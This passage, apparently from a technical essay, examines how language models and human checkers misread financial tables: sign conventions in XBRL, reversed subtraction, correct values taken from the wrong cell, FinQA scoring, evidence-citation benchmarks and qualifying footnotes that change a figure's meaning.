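A model that treats the 300 as an expense gets a net loss of 1,700 instead of 1,100. A checker who looks up the 300 will find it on the page, with no parentheses missing. To catch the mistake, the checker has to notice the order of the words in the label.

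Rows labeled "Net loss" can be confusing too. One company may print a loss of 1,100 there as 1,100, and another as (1,100). A reader who takes the parentheses as a double negative mistakes the loss for a profit.

The right sign can also depend on the question. If someone asks how large the net loss was, 1,100 is a natural answer, but a database that records the same result under net income should store it as −1,100. TAT-QA's scoring takes signs into account, so a model could describe the loss correctly in words and still lose the point if its number doesn't follow the gold answer's sign convention.

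### How XBRL determines the sign

XBRL stores each figure under a concept, a defined item such as interest expense. The concept's definition determines the sign, regardless of how the company prints the figure. This removes the ambiguity for users of the data, but preparers sometimes have to reverse the printed sign.

XBRL International's 2017 guidance gives the example of a company that prints interest expense as (437), in millions of dollars, because the expense reduces the total below it. The XBRL value should be positive, because the company had an interest expense of $437 million. A value of −437 would mean a negative expense, which is a kind of income.

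The same rule gives the following results for the invented company's 2025 figures, assuming that the company uses the concept "Income tax expense (benefit)" for its tax line. That name reverses the order in the company's printed label.

**Printed and stored signs for the invented company, 2025, in thousands of dollars**

| XBRL concept | Printed figure | Stored value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operating costs | (55,100) | 55,100 |
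| Operating income (loss) | (1,400) | −1,400 |
| Income tax expense (benefit) | 300 | −300 |
| Net income (loss) | (1,100) | −1,100 |

The costs are printed in parentheses but are positive in the data, while the tax figure is printed without them but is negative. Someone who copied the printed signs would get two of the four values wrong.

These mistakes occur in official filings. In *ESEF Errors and Common Pitfalls*, Ramanan (2021) describes wrong signs as a common and potentially serious error, based on XBRL International's analysis of hundreds of European company reports, but doesn't give a count. In one report, the cash flow statement showed interest paid as negative because it reduced the company's cash. The company also stored the value as negative, although the concept "Interest paid" requires a positive value.

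The European system produces a warning when a value has an unexpected sign. In one of Ramanan's examples, a company triggered the warning by reporting a negative amount for dividends received. The figure seemed to be money the company had paid out, so the concept was wrong rather than the sign. If the company had reversed the sign to clear the warning, its data would have shown a payment as dividend income.

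Viewing the filing on a screen doesn't always reveal a wrong sign, because some viewers rebuild the printed layout from the data and can reverse a sign for display. XBRL International describes a setting called a negated label, which typically makes a stored 437 appear as (437). A stored −437 without that setting would presumably look the same, so the checker would see what looks like the printed figure in both cases, even though one of the stored values is wrong.

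A conscientious checker who compares the raw data with the page might make the opposite mistake and change a correct value of 437 to −437, because the page shows the number in parentheses.

XBRL software can catch some wrong signs by checking whether related figures add up. In the guidance's example, sales of 12,725 minus cost of sales of 10,522 give a gross margin of 2,203. If the company stores the cost as −10,522, the software calculates 12,725 − (−10,522) = 23,247. The result is too high by 21,044, which is twice the cost of sales, so the check fails.

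Another kind of rule can reject negative values for concepts that should always be positive, such as cost of sales. But this doesn't work for net income or net interest, which can be positive or negative. Companies can also define some calculations themselves, and if one wrongly defines gross margin as sales plus cost of sales and also stores the cost as negative, the two mistakes cancel out and the check passes. XBRL International and Ramanan therefore recommend that people review the signs as well.

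### Counts of wrong signs in US filings

The clearest figures on how often companies file wrong signs come from a 2014 blog post, *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*, which gives counts from Calcbench, a financial data company. About 50% of XBRL filings with the SEC had switched signs, 8% to 12% had scale errors, and about 3% had errors in basic information such as the fiscal period or the balance sheet date.

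The post doesn't describe how Calcbench found the errors. The 50% is also a share of filings, and each filing has many figures, so most figures could still have had the right sign. A more informative comparison is that wrong signs affected at least four times as many filings as scale errors did, probably in part because some printed signs have to be reversed.

The situation may have improved since then. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* (2024) lists reminders about negative values from July 2016 and July 2017. Two later titles mention scaling errors, but no later title mentions negative values. This is weak evidence of improvement, because staff may choose topics for reasons other than how common an error is.

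Automatic checks have also become more widespread. In 2016, *SEC Filers Decreased Errors by 64 Percent* reported that drop among companies that used validation rules from XBRL US, the organisation that promotes the format in the United States. The figure covers errors of all kinds, so the change for sign errors alone could have been larger or smaller. XBRL US is still adding checks, and its *Approximate Public Exposure Periods for DQC Rules and Guidance* lists eight more for public comment between 1 December 2026 and 15 January 2027.

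### Subtracting in the wrong direction

A model can also read every sign correctly but subtract in the wrong order. In the invented table, total revenue rose from 51,100 in 2024 to 53,700. Subtracting the old figure from the new one gives 2,600, or growth of 5.1%. Reversing the order gives −2,600. If the model still divides by the 2024 figure, it reports a decline of 5.1%, which has the same digits as the right answer.

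This mistake is easier to make because column order varies. The invented table has the latest year first, as Bank of America's statements do, but other companies print the oldest year first. A model that assumes the wrong order will reverse every change it calculates. A checker can catch this by checking which figure is larger and which year each one belongs to. Searching the page for the answer doesn't help, because neither 2,600 nor 5.1% appears in the table.

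Costs in parentheses cause another problem. A model that keeps the signs and correctly subtracts old from new gets

$$-55{,}100 - (-46{,}900) = -8{,}200$$

It might then report that costs fell by $8.2 million, when they rose by that amount. If it divides −8,200 by −46,900, however, the minus signs cancel and it still gets the correct percentage increase of 17.5%.

Percentage growth from a loss is confusing even when the model reads and subtracts correctly. Suppose the invented company earns an operating profit of 700 in 2026, after its loss of 1,400. The improvement is 700 − (−1,400) = 2,100. Dividing by −1,400 gives −150%, which looks like a steep decline. Dividing by 1,400, the size of the loss, gives +150%. Some companies avoid the problem by printing "not meaningful" instead of a percentage.

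In *FINCHAIN*, Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025) counted errors in sign or direction on a benchmark of financial calculations. They wrote templates for 58 topics, such as compound interest, and a program filled in the numbers and calculated the correct answers. Six models answered the same 200 questions, and human reviewers labeled each answer with either "no error" or its main type of mistake.

**Errors in 200 FinChain answers per model**

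| Model | All errors | Sign or direction | Unit or precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 59 | 1 | 3 |
| Fin-R1 | 122 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 132 | 1 | 4 |
| Mathstral | 153 | 4 | 12 |
| Finance-Qwen | 180 | 0 | 4 |

Only 9 of the 1,200 answers (0.75%) had a sign or direction error as their main mistake. Finance-Qwen had none, but it got 90% of the questions wrong in other ways. A weak model can have a low count because reviewers labeled its answers with a more serious mistake. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

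The results also don't measure how often models lose signs in real documents. The questions supply the numbers directly, and Xie and colleagues designed them to test financial reasoning separately from document reading. A model therefore can't miss parentheses in a scan or mistake the order of the years in table headers. The low rate suggests that models usually subtract in the right direction when the inputs are clear.

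Even the published example of a sign error is debatable. GPT-5-mini calculated a change as new minus original and got about −0.123, while the gold answer was calculated as original minus new. New minus original is the usual method, so whether the model made a mistake depends on how clearly the question asked for the opposite, which the published excerpt doesn't show.

FinChain's automatic scoring would also mark this answer wrong. It allows a difference of up to 5% from the gold answer, but a number with a flipped sign always differs by 200%:

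$$\frac{|-a - a|}{|a|} = 2$$

However, the scoring depends on copying the answer correctly from the model's solution, and Xie and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to do this. They told it three times to keep negative signs as they are. In one of those instructions, they specifically told it not to change −0.2636 to 2636.0, presumably because GPT-4.1 had made a mistake like that.

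## The right number from the wrong row or column

A model can get the digits, scale and sign right and still take the number from the wrong cell. This usually produces a wrong figure, like the −2,874 that Qwen3.5-9B reported for Bank of America. But sometimes the wrong cell has the same value as the right one, so the answer is correct by luck.

The mistake can also happen when the table is converted to text, before the model chooses a cell. *ParseBench-2* lists outputs with swapped row labels or the wrong year in a column header, such as 2022 instead of 2023. A model that works from such an output can pick the cell with the right label and still report another year's figure. A checker who compares the answer only with the converted text will find nothing wrong.

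### Why the same number appears in several cells

Some balances don't change from year to year. A company that neither issues nor buys back shares reports the same share count in both years, and a loan balance stays the same until the company repays some of it.

Other repeats come from the way accountants build tables. Many reports show a balance, such as the value of equipment, at the start and end of each year. If equipment is worth 8,500 at the end of 2024, that number appears as both the closing balance for 2024 and the opening balance for 2025. A subtotal with only one component also repeats a number. If a company's only debt is a bank loan of 6,000, the table shows 6,000 for both the loan and total borrowings.

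Zeros are common too, and rounding makes small figures look alike. In a table in millions, $1.6 million and $2.4 million both become 2. Suppose a column has ten small figures, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. The probability that at least two of them are equal is

$$1 - \frac{19}{20} \times \frac{18}{20} \times \cdots \times \frac{11}{20} \approx 0.93$$

Real figures are less evenly spread, which tends to make matches even more likely.

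*Beyond Top-K* (2026), a paper on finding information in long documents, reports 58,791 numbers but only 15,960 distinct values in a large Indian financial document that consists mostly of tables. Each value therefore appears 3.68 times on average, though years and other labels may account for some of the repetition. The document also mixes two scales, lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so the same digits in two tables can stand for amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

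### Right by luck, or wrong but on the page

In the invented table, a model that reads the 2024 column instead of the 2025 column still gets 2025 service revenue right, because the figure is 12,500 in both years. For 2025 product revenue, the same mistake gives 38,600 instead of 41,200, which is $2.6 million too low.

A correct number from the wrong column does no harm to someone who only wanted the service revenue, but it is misleading when treated as evidence that the model reads columns correctly. A benchmark counts it as a success, and a training set can reward the model for using the wrong column. It can also cause errors later if a spreadsheet stores a link to the cell as well as the number. If the company restates its 2024 service revenue as 12,900, the spreadsheet's 2025 figure will change too.

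A wrong figure that appears elsewhere on the page gives the user the wrong value and is easy for a checker to accept. A checker who searches for 38,600 finds it in the product revenue row, with the right digits and scale, and has to look at the column header to see the problem. Such mistakes made up 43% of the wrong answers with genuine quotes in Nandula's test.

A checker who knows the correct value will catch a wrong figure but miss a correct one that the model took from the wrong cell. To catch that error, the checker has to see which cell the model used or ask the model another question.

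### Execution accuracy and program accuracy

FinQA's two scores differ for answers that are correct by luck. Suppose the question is how much the invented company's total revenue changed from 2024 to 2025. The gold program is subtract(53,700, 51,100), which gives 2,600.

A model that mistakenly uses product revenue writes subtract(41,200, 38,600). This also gives 2,600, because service revenue didn't change and product revenue accounts for the whole increase.

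Both results are 2,600, so the model gets the point for execution accuracy. It gets none for program accuracy, because in symbols the gold program is a − b and the model's is c − d, which aren't equivalent.

Another model might add product and service revenue for each year and then subtract the totals:

add(41,200, 12,500), add(38,600, 12,500), subtract(#0, #1)

This is a valid way to calculate the change, and it also gives 2,600. Program accuracy still counts it as wrong, because the scorer doesn't take into account that product and service revenue add up to total revenue.

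Program accuracy can also miss a wrong-cell match, because a program usually contains the number but not the cell it came from. Service revenue as a share of 2025 total revenue is divide(12,500, 53,700), or 23.3%. The program is the same whether the model took 12,500 from the 2025 column or the 2024 column. FinQA's annotators also marked the table rows that contain the evidence, but that doesn't help here because both years are in the same row.

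One of the errors Chen and colleagues published shows how equal values can hide a missing step. The question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares (shares promised to employees who don't fully own them yet). The table lists 762 shares in 2009 and 713 in 2010, with a value of 42 per share in both years. The gold program multiplies each year's shares by their value, which gives 32,004 and 29,946, a fall of 6.4%.

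The model left out the values and calculated (713 − 762) ÷ 762, which is also a fall of 6.4%. If the 2010 value had been 45, the total would have risen by 0.3%, and the model's program would still have given a fall of 6.4%. A person who noticed that the two values were equal could have taken the same shortcut on purpose, and we can't tell from the program alone whether the model noticed.

**FinQA scores, in percent**

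| | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best model in the 2021 study | 61.24 | 58.86 | 2.38 |
| Same model, given the right evidence | 70.00 | 68.76 | 1.24 |
| Finance experts | 91.16 | 87.49 | 3.67 |
| Crowd workers | 50.68 | 48.17 | 2.51 |

These are corrected scores. The paper's introduction still gives 65.05% for the best model, a figure from before the team fixed a bug that had inflated the results.

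Chen and colleagues don't estimate how much of the difference comes from lucky answers and how much from valid programs that the program score rejects. The experts' scores suggest that valid alternatives matter a lot, because their difference of 3.67 points is larger than the model's and finance professionals are unlikely to reach that many right answers by luck. The two experts also agreed with each other less on programs (86.76%) than on answers (92.65%). The comparison is rough, since the experts answered only 200 questions and their difference amounts to about seven questions.

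For the best model, 2.38 points is about 27 of the 1,147 test questions, so at most about 27 of its right answers came from lucky programs that the program score could detect. The number of cases where the model took a matching value from the wrong cell and still produced an identical program is unknown.

### Programs that give the right answer for the wrong reason

Researchers had studied lucky programs for years before FinQA because many systems learned from questions and answers alone. Without gold programs, these systems search for programs that produce the right answer, and some of the programs they find don't match the meaning of the question. Pasupat and Liang (2016) call these mismatched programs spurious in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*.

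In one example, a table lists an athlete's results and the question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The answer is Thailand, in 2007. One spurious program gets this answer by picking the first-place finish with the longest time, a relay in Thailand. Another takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts 1, and returns the venue for 2007.

Pasupat and Liang's search found, on average, about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer. For 252 questions, the researchers had also written a correct program by hand, and on average about 3,000 of the programs found were equivalent to it. The counts varied widely between questions, but most of the programs with the right answer were probably spurious.

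Pasupat and Liang exposed them by changing the table. They kept the columns but redrew the values in each one, so that a program had to follow the question to keep getting the right answer. On one altered table, the right answer was China. The program that selected the longest time failed because it returned Germany. The program that subtracted a year again returned the right answer by luck, but it failed on another altered table, where it returned China and the right answer was Finland.

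For each question, they generated 30 altered tables and chose five for people to answer. They first grouped programs that gave the same results on all 30 tables, and then looked for the five tables that would leave the least uncertainty about which group was correct. The remaining uncertainty is

$$H = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_t |F_t| \log |F_t|$$

|Q| is the number of groups, and |F_t| is the number of groups that give the set of answers t on the chosen tables. Suppose there are eight groups. A table that splits them four and four leaves an uncertainty of 2 bits (using logarithms to base 2), while one that splits them seven and one leaves about 2.5 bits. The even split is more informative because it is sure to rule out half the groups.

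With correct answers for the five tables, the method ruled out 98.3% of spurious programs. Crowd workers' answers were less reliable, ruling out every program in 11.3% of questions and the correct group in 9%. Some of the altered tables made no sense, for example by dating a person's death before their birth. On the remaining questions, the workers' answers ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs.

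Later researchers used related questions or inputs for the same purpose. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used a dataset that pairs each true-or-false statement with four images. A random guess is right on one image half the time, but on all four only 1/16 of the time. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021), Gupta, Singh and Gardner favored programs that treat the same phrase the same way across related inputs. Together with a more consistent programming language, this improved on the best earlier result on a visual reasoning dataset by 10 percentage points.

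*Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) compares the programs with each other instead and filters out those whose results differ most from the rest. This could fail if most of the programs make the same column mistake, because the correct ones would then be the outliers.

A checker can use the same idea on a financial table without writing programs. In the invented table, a model that reads the 2024 column instead of the 2025 column gets only one of the seven rows right, service revenue. A question about any other row will expose the mistake if the model makes it again.

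### Scoring the cells as well as the answer

Another approach is to make the model identify its evidence and to score that too. *SemEval-2021 Task 9* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that did this with SEM-TAB-FACTS, a dataset of tables from scientific articles. Systems had to decide whether a table supported a statement, refuted it or left it undecided. In a separate task, they had to select the smallest set of cells needed to judge the statement. Those cells had to be enough for a person to reach a reasonable verdict with all the others blurred out.

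One of the tables, from a finance journal, lists 133 companies for Hong Kong and 133 for South Korea. A system checking a statement about South Korea could take the number from the Hong Kong row and still reach the right verdict, but it would lose points for selecting the wrong cell. Some statements can be checked using any of several sets of cells, so the scorer compares the system's choice with each set and keeps the highest score.

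The evidence labels seem fairly reliable. Three of the researchers labeled the same 102 statements and agreed completely on 92. They disagreed on the verdict for five and on the evidence alone for another five.

The team with the best official verdict score reached 88.74 out of 100 without undecided statements and 84.48 with them. It scored only 62.14 for selecting cells, where the best official score was 65.17. Simply choosing cells that shared words with the statement scored 47.39.

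The verdict score counts statements and the cell score counts cells, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of lucky verdicts. The tasks also differ from copying a single figure, because Wang and colleagues told the people writing statements to avoid any that needed only one cell.

These systems date from 2021, but newer models have had the same problem. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025) tested five language models on claims about tables in scientific papers. Each model got both the verdict and the cells right in fewer than half of the cases, even when the cells were scored leniently.

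*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 40.6 pages. The models had to mark their evidence with a box on the page. GPT-5.4 averaged 87.1 out of 100 for its answers, but it gave both a good answer and good evidence on only 59.0% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did both on 76.0%, the highest share of any model tested. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

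Citing the wrong page or the wrong part of a page caused 34.8% to 51.7% of the failures on the joint score, depending on the model, while badly drawn boxes caused only 1% to 5%. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's joint score from 22.4 to 33.8.

But CiteVQA would miss many of the mistakes in this section. It treats a whole table as one piece of evidence, so a model that reads the wrong column can still cite the right table. It probably also leaves out many questions whose evidence is repeated. Ma and colleagues identified essential evidence by hiding one piece at a time and checking whether a model could still answer. They discarded a question if no single piece was essential, as can happen when the same number appears in two places.

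### Checking page citations with AtomCite

In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks citations after a model has answered. It splits the answer into claims and pairs each with the page the model cited. A language model then checks each claim against the text extracted from that page and, separately, against an image of the page. If only one check supports the claim, the system usually follows the image check, but if the other check contradicts the claim, the system keeps the claim and flags it.

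Only the cited page counts towards the verdict. If it doesn't support the claim, the system looks at up to two pages on either side. It changes the citation if one of those pages supports the claim, and otherwise removes the claim.

To collect real citation errors, Qian and colleagues had six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answer questions about scanned documents such as forms, letters and reports. They looked for claims that contained the right answer but cited a page without known evidence for it, and found 2,468. These possible errors made up 44.7% to 61.2% of the cited claims that contained the right answer, depending on the model.

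The labels needed checking because the same evidence can appear on several pages. Two annotators, who saw only the claim and the cited page, reviewed all 914 cases in which any of the tested checking methods disagreed with the label. They also reviewed a sample of 50 from the other 1,554 cases and found no wrong labels in it. In total, the team counted 1,909 genuine errors and 450 claims that the cited page supported, and excluded 109 on which the annotators disagreed.

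AtomCite detected 97.3% to 98.6% of the genuine errors, depending on which company's model it used. It wrongly rejected 5.4% to 12.3% of the 450 supported claims. A version that used only extracted text detected at least 99.7% of the errors, but it rejected 43.8% to 49.3% of the supported claims. Before the audit, the text-only version had looked better because many of its false alarms matched wrong labels.

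Every error that AtomCite missed was a claim that the page partly supported. The 1,909 errors included 240 such claims, and the system missed roughly 11% to 21% of those 240. An equivalent claim about the invented table would be "Operating income fell by $5.6 million because wages rose." The table supports the amount but not the reason. A human checker could also accept this claim after finding the number on the page.

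The results don't show how well AtomCite would handle dense financial statements. AtomCite checks whether a page supports a claim, not which cell the model used. If a model reads 12,500 from the 2024 column, reports it as 2025 service revenue and cites the right page, AtomCite should accept the claim because the page also gives 12,500 for 2025.

### Does the cell matter if the value is right?

If a user needs a single figure that nobody will use again, it seems reasonable not to care how a model found it, as long as it's correct. An analyst who needs the 2025 service revenue loses nothing if the model took the correct figure, 12,500, from the 2024 column.

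Strict evidence scoring can also reject good answers. The closing balance for 2024 and the opening balance for 2025 are the same amount by definition, so either cell is good evidence unless the company has restated the opening balance. FinQA's program score rejects valid calculations, and 450 of the 2,468 possible errors in Qian and colleagues' data turned out to be supported claims.

Matching text is weak evidence that two places state the same fact. Qian and colleagues used software to search the documents for other pages with nearly the same evidence. Annotators checked 76 of the pages the software added and judged only 60.5% to be fully equivalent.

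The objection is much weaker when people use the answer to judge or train a model, because they want to know whether the model will get the next figure right, and a match between two equal cells is little evidence of that. Questions about rows where the two years differ are more useful than questions about rows like service revenue. Benchmark designers could also change one of two equal values and ask the question again, as Pasupat and Liang did with whole tables. If the 2024 service revenue becomes 12,900 and the model's answer for 2025 changes with it, the model was reading the wrong column.

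## Footnotes that change what a figure means

A model can copy the right digits from the right cell, with the right scale and sign, and still give a misleading answer because it left out a footnote. Many notes under a table can be left out harmlessly, such as those that name a source or spell out an abbreviation. But a qualifying footnote can change what a figure means in at least five ways.

**Types of qualifying footnote, with invented examples**

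| What the note changes | Example | Mistake if the answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Excludes a business sold in June 2025" | The reader thinks the figure covers the whole company |
| Comparability | "2024 not restated for the new accounting policy" | The reader compares two years that follow different rules |
| Basis | "Pro forma, as if the merger had taken place on 1 January" | The reader takes a hypothetical result for an actual one |
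| Period | "Ten months from the date of acquisition" | The reader compares ten months with twelve |
| Unit | "In euros", in a table otherwise in dollars | The reader gets the wrong currency |

Basis notes also include "unaudited" and "adjusted", which usually means that the company left out items it considers unusual.

A footnote about the period a figure covers can reverse an apparent trend. Suppose a subsidiary had sales of 11,000 in 2024 and 10,000 in 2025, but according to a footnote, the 2025 figure covers only ten months. Sales seem to have fallen by 9.1%, but average monthly sales rose by 9.1%, from 917 to 1,000.

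If a company restates its 2024 costs, the new report and the earlier report show different figures for that year. A checker who uses the earlier report might "correct" a figure that the model copied accurately from the new one.

### Correct arithmetic, different businesses

The note in the invented table combines coverage and comparability. The 2025 operating costs exclude a business sold in June 2025, while the 2024 costs still include it. The year-on-year change is

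$$\frac{55{,}100 - 46{,}900}{46{,}900} = \frac{8{,}200}{46{,}900} \approx 17.5\%$$

The arithmetic is right, but to compare like with like, we'd have to subtract the sold business's costs, s, from the 2024 figure:

$$\text{growth} = \frac{55{,}100}{46{,}900 - s} - 1$$

If the sold business had costs of 2,000 in 2024, the costs of the remaining business rose by 22.7%. If it had costs of 6,000, they rose by 34.7%, about twice the 17.5% in the answer. The note doesn't give the sold business's costs, so a reader can tell that 17.5% is too low for the remaining business but not by how much.

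The note also affects rows that have no mark. Operating income depends on operating costs, so its $5.6 million fall is also a comparison between different businesses. A checker who looks only at the operating income row will see no reason for caution. It's unclear whether revenue excludes the sold business. If revenue includes that business's sales up to June while costs exclude its spending, the company's 2025 loss looks smaller than it was.

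### Five ways to lose a note

First, the mark can disappear when software reads the page. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) tested ways of converting history books into text and found that footnotes often had the highest concentration of errors. The software often misread the small raised numbers, replaced them with symbols or left them out. Books differ from financial tables, but the marks are just as small. If the output keeps the note below the table, a checker can see that its "(1)" has no matching mark, but output that contains only the grid gives no sign that a mark is missing.

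Software can also read the footnote mark as part of the number. If 55,100 has a raised 1 after it, the software may read 55,1001, and a program that tidies the commas will turn this into 551,001. A one-digit mark d turns a whole number x into 10x + d, which is about ten times too large. The error is visible because the digits no longer match the page and the column no longer adds up. *ParseBench-2* classes this error as critical, meaning that it can mislead a reader.

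A footnote mark is harder to spot when it fuses with a decimal. Earnings of 1.08 per share with a note 2 become 1.082, which is only 0.2% too high and looks like a more precise figure. A "(1)" in its own cell looks exactly like an accounting negative. In the invented table, the mark follows the row label, so fusion would produce "Operating costs1" and leave the number unchanged. *DOCR-Inspector* (2025), which classifies document-parsing errors, has a category for raised characters that become ordinary text.

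Software can also extract the note but lose its connection to the cell, so a reader can't tell which figure it qualifies. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes one remedy for tables in scientific articles, in which the program replaces the mark in a cell with the text of the note, in brackets. The program can't match the mark to the note if the number or letter beside the note below the table is printed at normal height.

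Sometimes the note is on another page. *PubTables-v2* (Smock, Sokolov and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,492 tables that continue over several pages, up to 13. If the notes appear only after the last row, a program that reads one page at a time processes the marks on earlier pages without their notes. It may output a mark with no note, which an attentive reader can notice.

Smock and colleagues found that reading pages separately also makes the extracted tables themselves less accurate. They scored structure and content on a scale from 0 to 1. The best small model scored 0.577 when it read page by page, and 0.750 when another model predicted which tables continued across pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received whole documents, scored 0.931.

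Finally, a model can read the note correctly but leave it out of the answer. Its instructions may require this. *HCT-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about complicated tables, requires models to return only the final answer, which leaves no room for a warning about comparability.

A lost footnote mark, a detached note, a note on another page and a deliberate omission all look the same to a reader who sees only "operating costs rose 17.5%". Of the possible footnote errors, only a mark fused with the figure changes the number itself.

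### How well models attach footnote marks

The best measurement of footnote marks comes from *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (Lin, Low and colleagues, 2026). The paper used clinical trial plans to test language models that can run programs and view page images. These plans contain schedules with a row for each activity, such as a blood test, and a column for each visit. An X shows that an activity takes place at a visit, and footnote marks can apply to a row, a column or a single cell.

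The score checks whether each mark is in the right place:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap \hat{A}|}{|A| + |\hat{A}|}$$

A is the set of correct marks with their positions, and Â is the set in the model's output. On a page with 20 marks, a model that outputs 20 marks and places 17 of them correctly scores 2 × 17 ÷ (20 + 20), or 85%. In the invented table, a model that moved the only mark from operating costs to operating income would score zero.

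In one test, the models received 86 single pages. In the other, they had to find the schedules in 37 complete trial plans, and a missed page scored zero.

**Scores for placing footnote marks, in percent, from Lin and colleagues**

| Model | Complete plans | Single pages | Pages with usable stored text | Pages without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6-Astra | 84.5 | 83.7 | 80.3 | 92.2 |
| Opus 5 | 83.9 | 85.3 | 83.1 | 90.8 |
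| Kimi-K3 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.0 | 84.0 | 80.7 | 92.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 86.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 77.4 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.4 | 44.9 | 58.9 | 10.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.5 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 75.1 |

The last two columns separate the 61 single pages with a usable text layer from the 25 that were scanned, garbled or otherwise readable only as images. Surprisingly, every model except DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on the second group. One possible reason is that text copied from a PDF often loses the raised position of a mark, which is still visible in the image.

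The 25 pages may also have had simpler tables, since the models placed the X marks better on them too. But for five of the six strongest models, the improvement was larger for footnote marks than for X marks, which somewhat supports the first explanation.

These scores probably understate what a human reader could recover, because the scoring doesn't count marks written as plain text. This rule particularly lowered the score of Mistral OCR, the best text-recognition system at placing X marks. The highest footnote score among the eight specialised systems was 70.8%, from LightOnOCR-2-1B.

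The reference answers may also contain mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 drafted them, an expert checked every field against the document, and a lead annotator reviewed the result. Checking a draft is easier than writing the answers from scratch, but it relies on the experts to notice what the model missed.

Lin and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on complete plans from 42.5% to 78.6% by giving it a written procedure for these schedules and a program that checked the structure of its output.

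Even a perfect score would show only that a model put the footnote marks in the right places, not that it understood a note or used it in an answer.

### Few benchmarks test the notes themselves

Researchers have measured footnote mistakes much less than mistakes of scale, sign or cell. No one seems to have published a set of financial-table questions that a model can answer only by reading a footnote. *FinCriticalED* chose some pages for their tiny footnotes, but footnotes are not one of its five types of fact.

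The way people build benchmarks can exclude questions that depend on footnotes. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a language model wrote questions about tables in documents, under instructions that the table alone must supply each answer. This rules out questions that depend on a note in the text below the table, though a note inside the table could still qualify. The instructions also ruled out arithmetic, so the questions can't ask for a year-on-year change.

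The dataset from Smock and colleagues could help fill part of this gap. It includes 548,414 tables on full pages, each linked to its caption and any notes below it, and they know of no earlier large-scale dataset of this kind. However, the tables come from biomedical articles, and the links connect notes to whole tables. For the invented table, the link would show that the note belongs to the table but not that it qualifies operating costs.

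### Whether readers look at notes

There is some evidence that investors skip notes. Journal of Accountancy's *Where Do Investors Prefer to Find Nonfinancial Information?* (2010) describes an experiment with 73 investment professionals and 118 private investors. They had to judge a real technology company's risk and predict its share price using a disguised version of its annual report on a website. Software recorded which sections they opened.

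The report had 21 numbered notes. Of the professionals, 94% opened at least one financial statement but only 68% opened at least one note. Of the private investors, 30% opened a note. The most popular note, on events after the end of the financial year, was opened by 37% of the professionals, and 12 of the others were each opened by fewer than 20% of them.

Investors who didn't open a note sometimes found the same information elsewhere. Only 1.5% of the professionals read about acquisitions in the notes, while 56.7% read about them in management's discussion of the results.

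These were also long notes to the accounts, each behind its own link. Reading a line just below a table takes much less effort, so people probably read such lines more often. But checkers who only want to confirm a number may have less reason to read notes than investors trying to value a company. The experiment is more relevant to notes on another page than to lines below a table. Disclosure Hub's *limitations of investors get on the same page* (2017) quotes a study that similarly concluded that even fairly sophisticated investors don't fully process information from several financial statements.

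### When an omission makes an answer wrong

Whether an answer needs the note depends partly on the question. $55.1 million is correct without it if someone asks what operating costs the company reported for 2025, but 17.5% is wrong if they ask how much the costs of the remaining business rose. "How much did operating costs rise?" is harder to answer. 17.5% describes the printed figures correctly, but the person asking probably wants to know whether the company is spending more on the same activities.

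Leaving out a unit or period note usually makes the answer false, because it presents euros as dollars or ten months as a year. Leaving out "unaudited" usually just makes the answer incomplete, because the number doesn't change. But a lender who can accept only audited figures would consider that a serious omission.

The importance of a footnote about coverage or comparability depends largely on the amounts involved. If the sold business had costs of only 50 in 2024, like-for-like growth would be 17.6%, and hardly anyone would care about the difference. If its costs were 6,000, the omission would hide half of the increase. The page doesn't show the sold business's costs, so two careful graders could reasonably disagree about the same answer.

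Requiring a model to repeat every note would avoid this disagreement, but it would penalize good short answers and could make the important note harder to find among trivial ones. A more practical rule is to require a note when the question compares two figures and the note applies to only one of them. This rule would require the note for 17.5% but not for $55.1 million.

Graders also need to see the note. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested language models as judges of answers about financial data, including 44 answers that gave a figure the wrong label. The stronger judge rejected all 44 when it had a data dictionary, which, like a footnote, explains what a number covers. It did better with the dictionary than with the data alone on 9 of 13 questions and worse on none. In exploratory tests, a simpler check that each quoted percentage appeared in the data passed 31 of 35 misleading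 answers of one kind.

Benchmark designers could avoid some of the difficulty by asking about the note directly. For the invented table, they could ask whether the operating costs for 2024 and 2025 cover the same businesses. The answer is no, and a model can't work that out from the numbers.

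## How well people catch wrong figures by eye

Most of the evidence on visual checking, where a person compares a copied value with its source by eye, comes from data-entry experiments. Students compared numbers, letters and words on paper forms with the same items on a screen, which is easier than checking a financial table. The researchers knew the right answer for every item, so they could count how many errors remained.

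### Students checking data sheets

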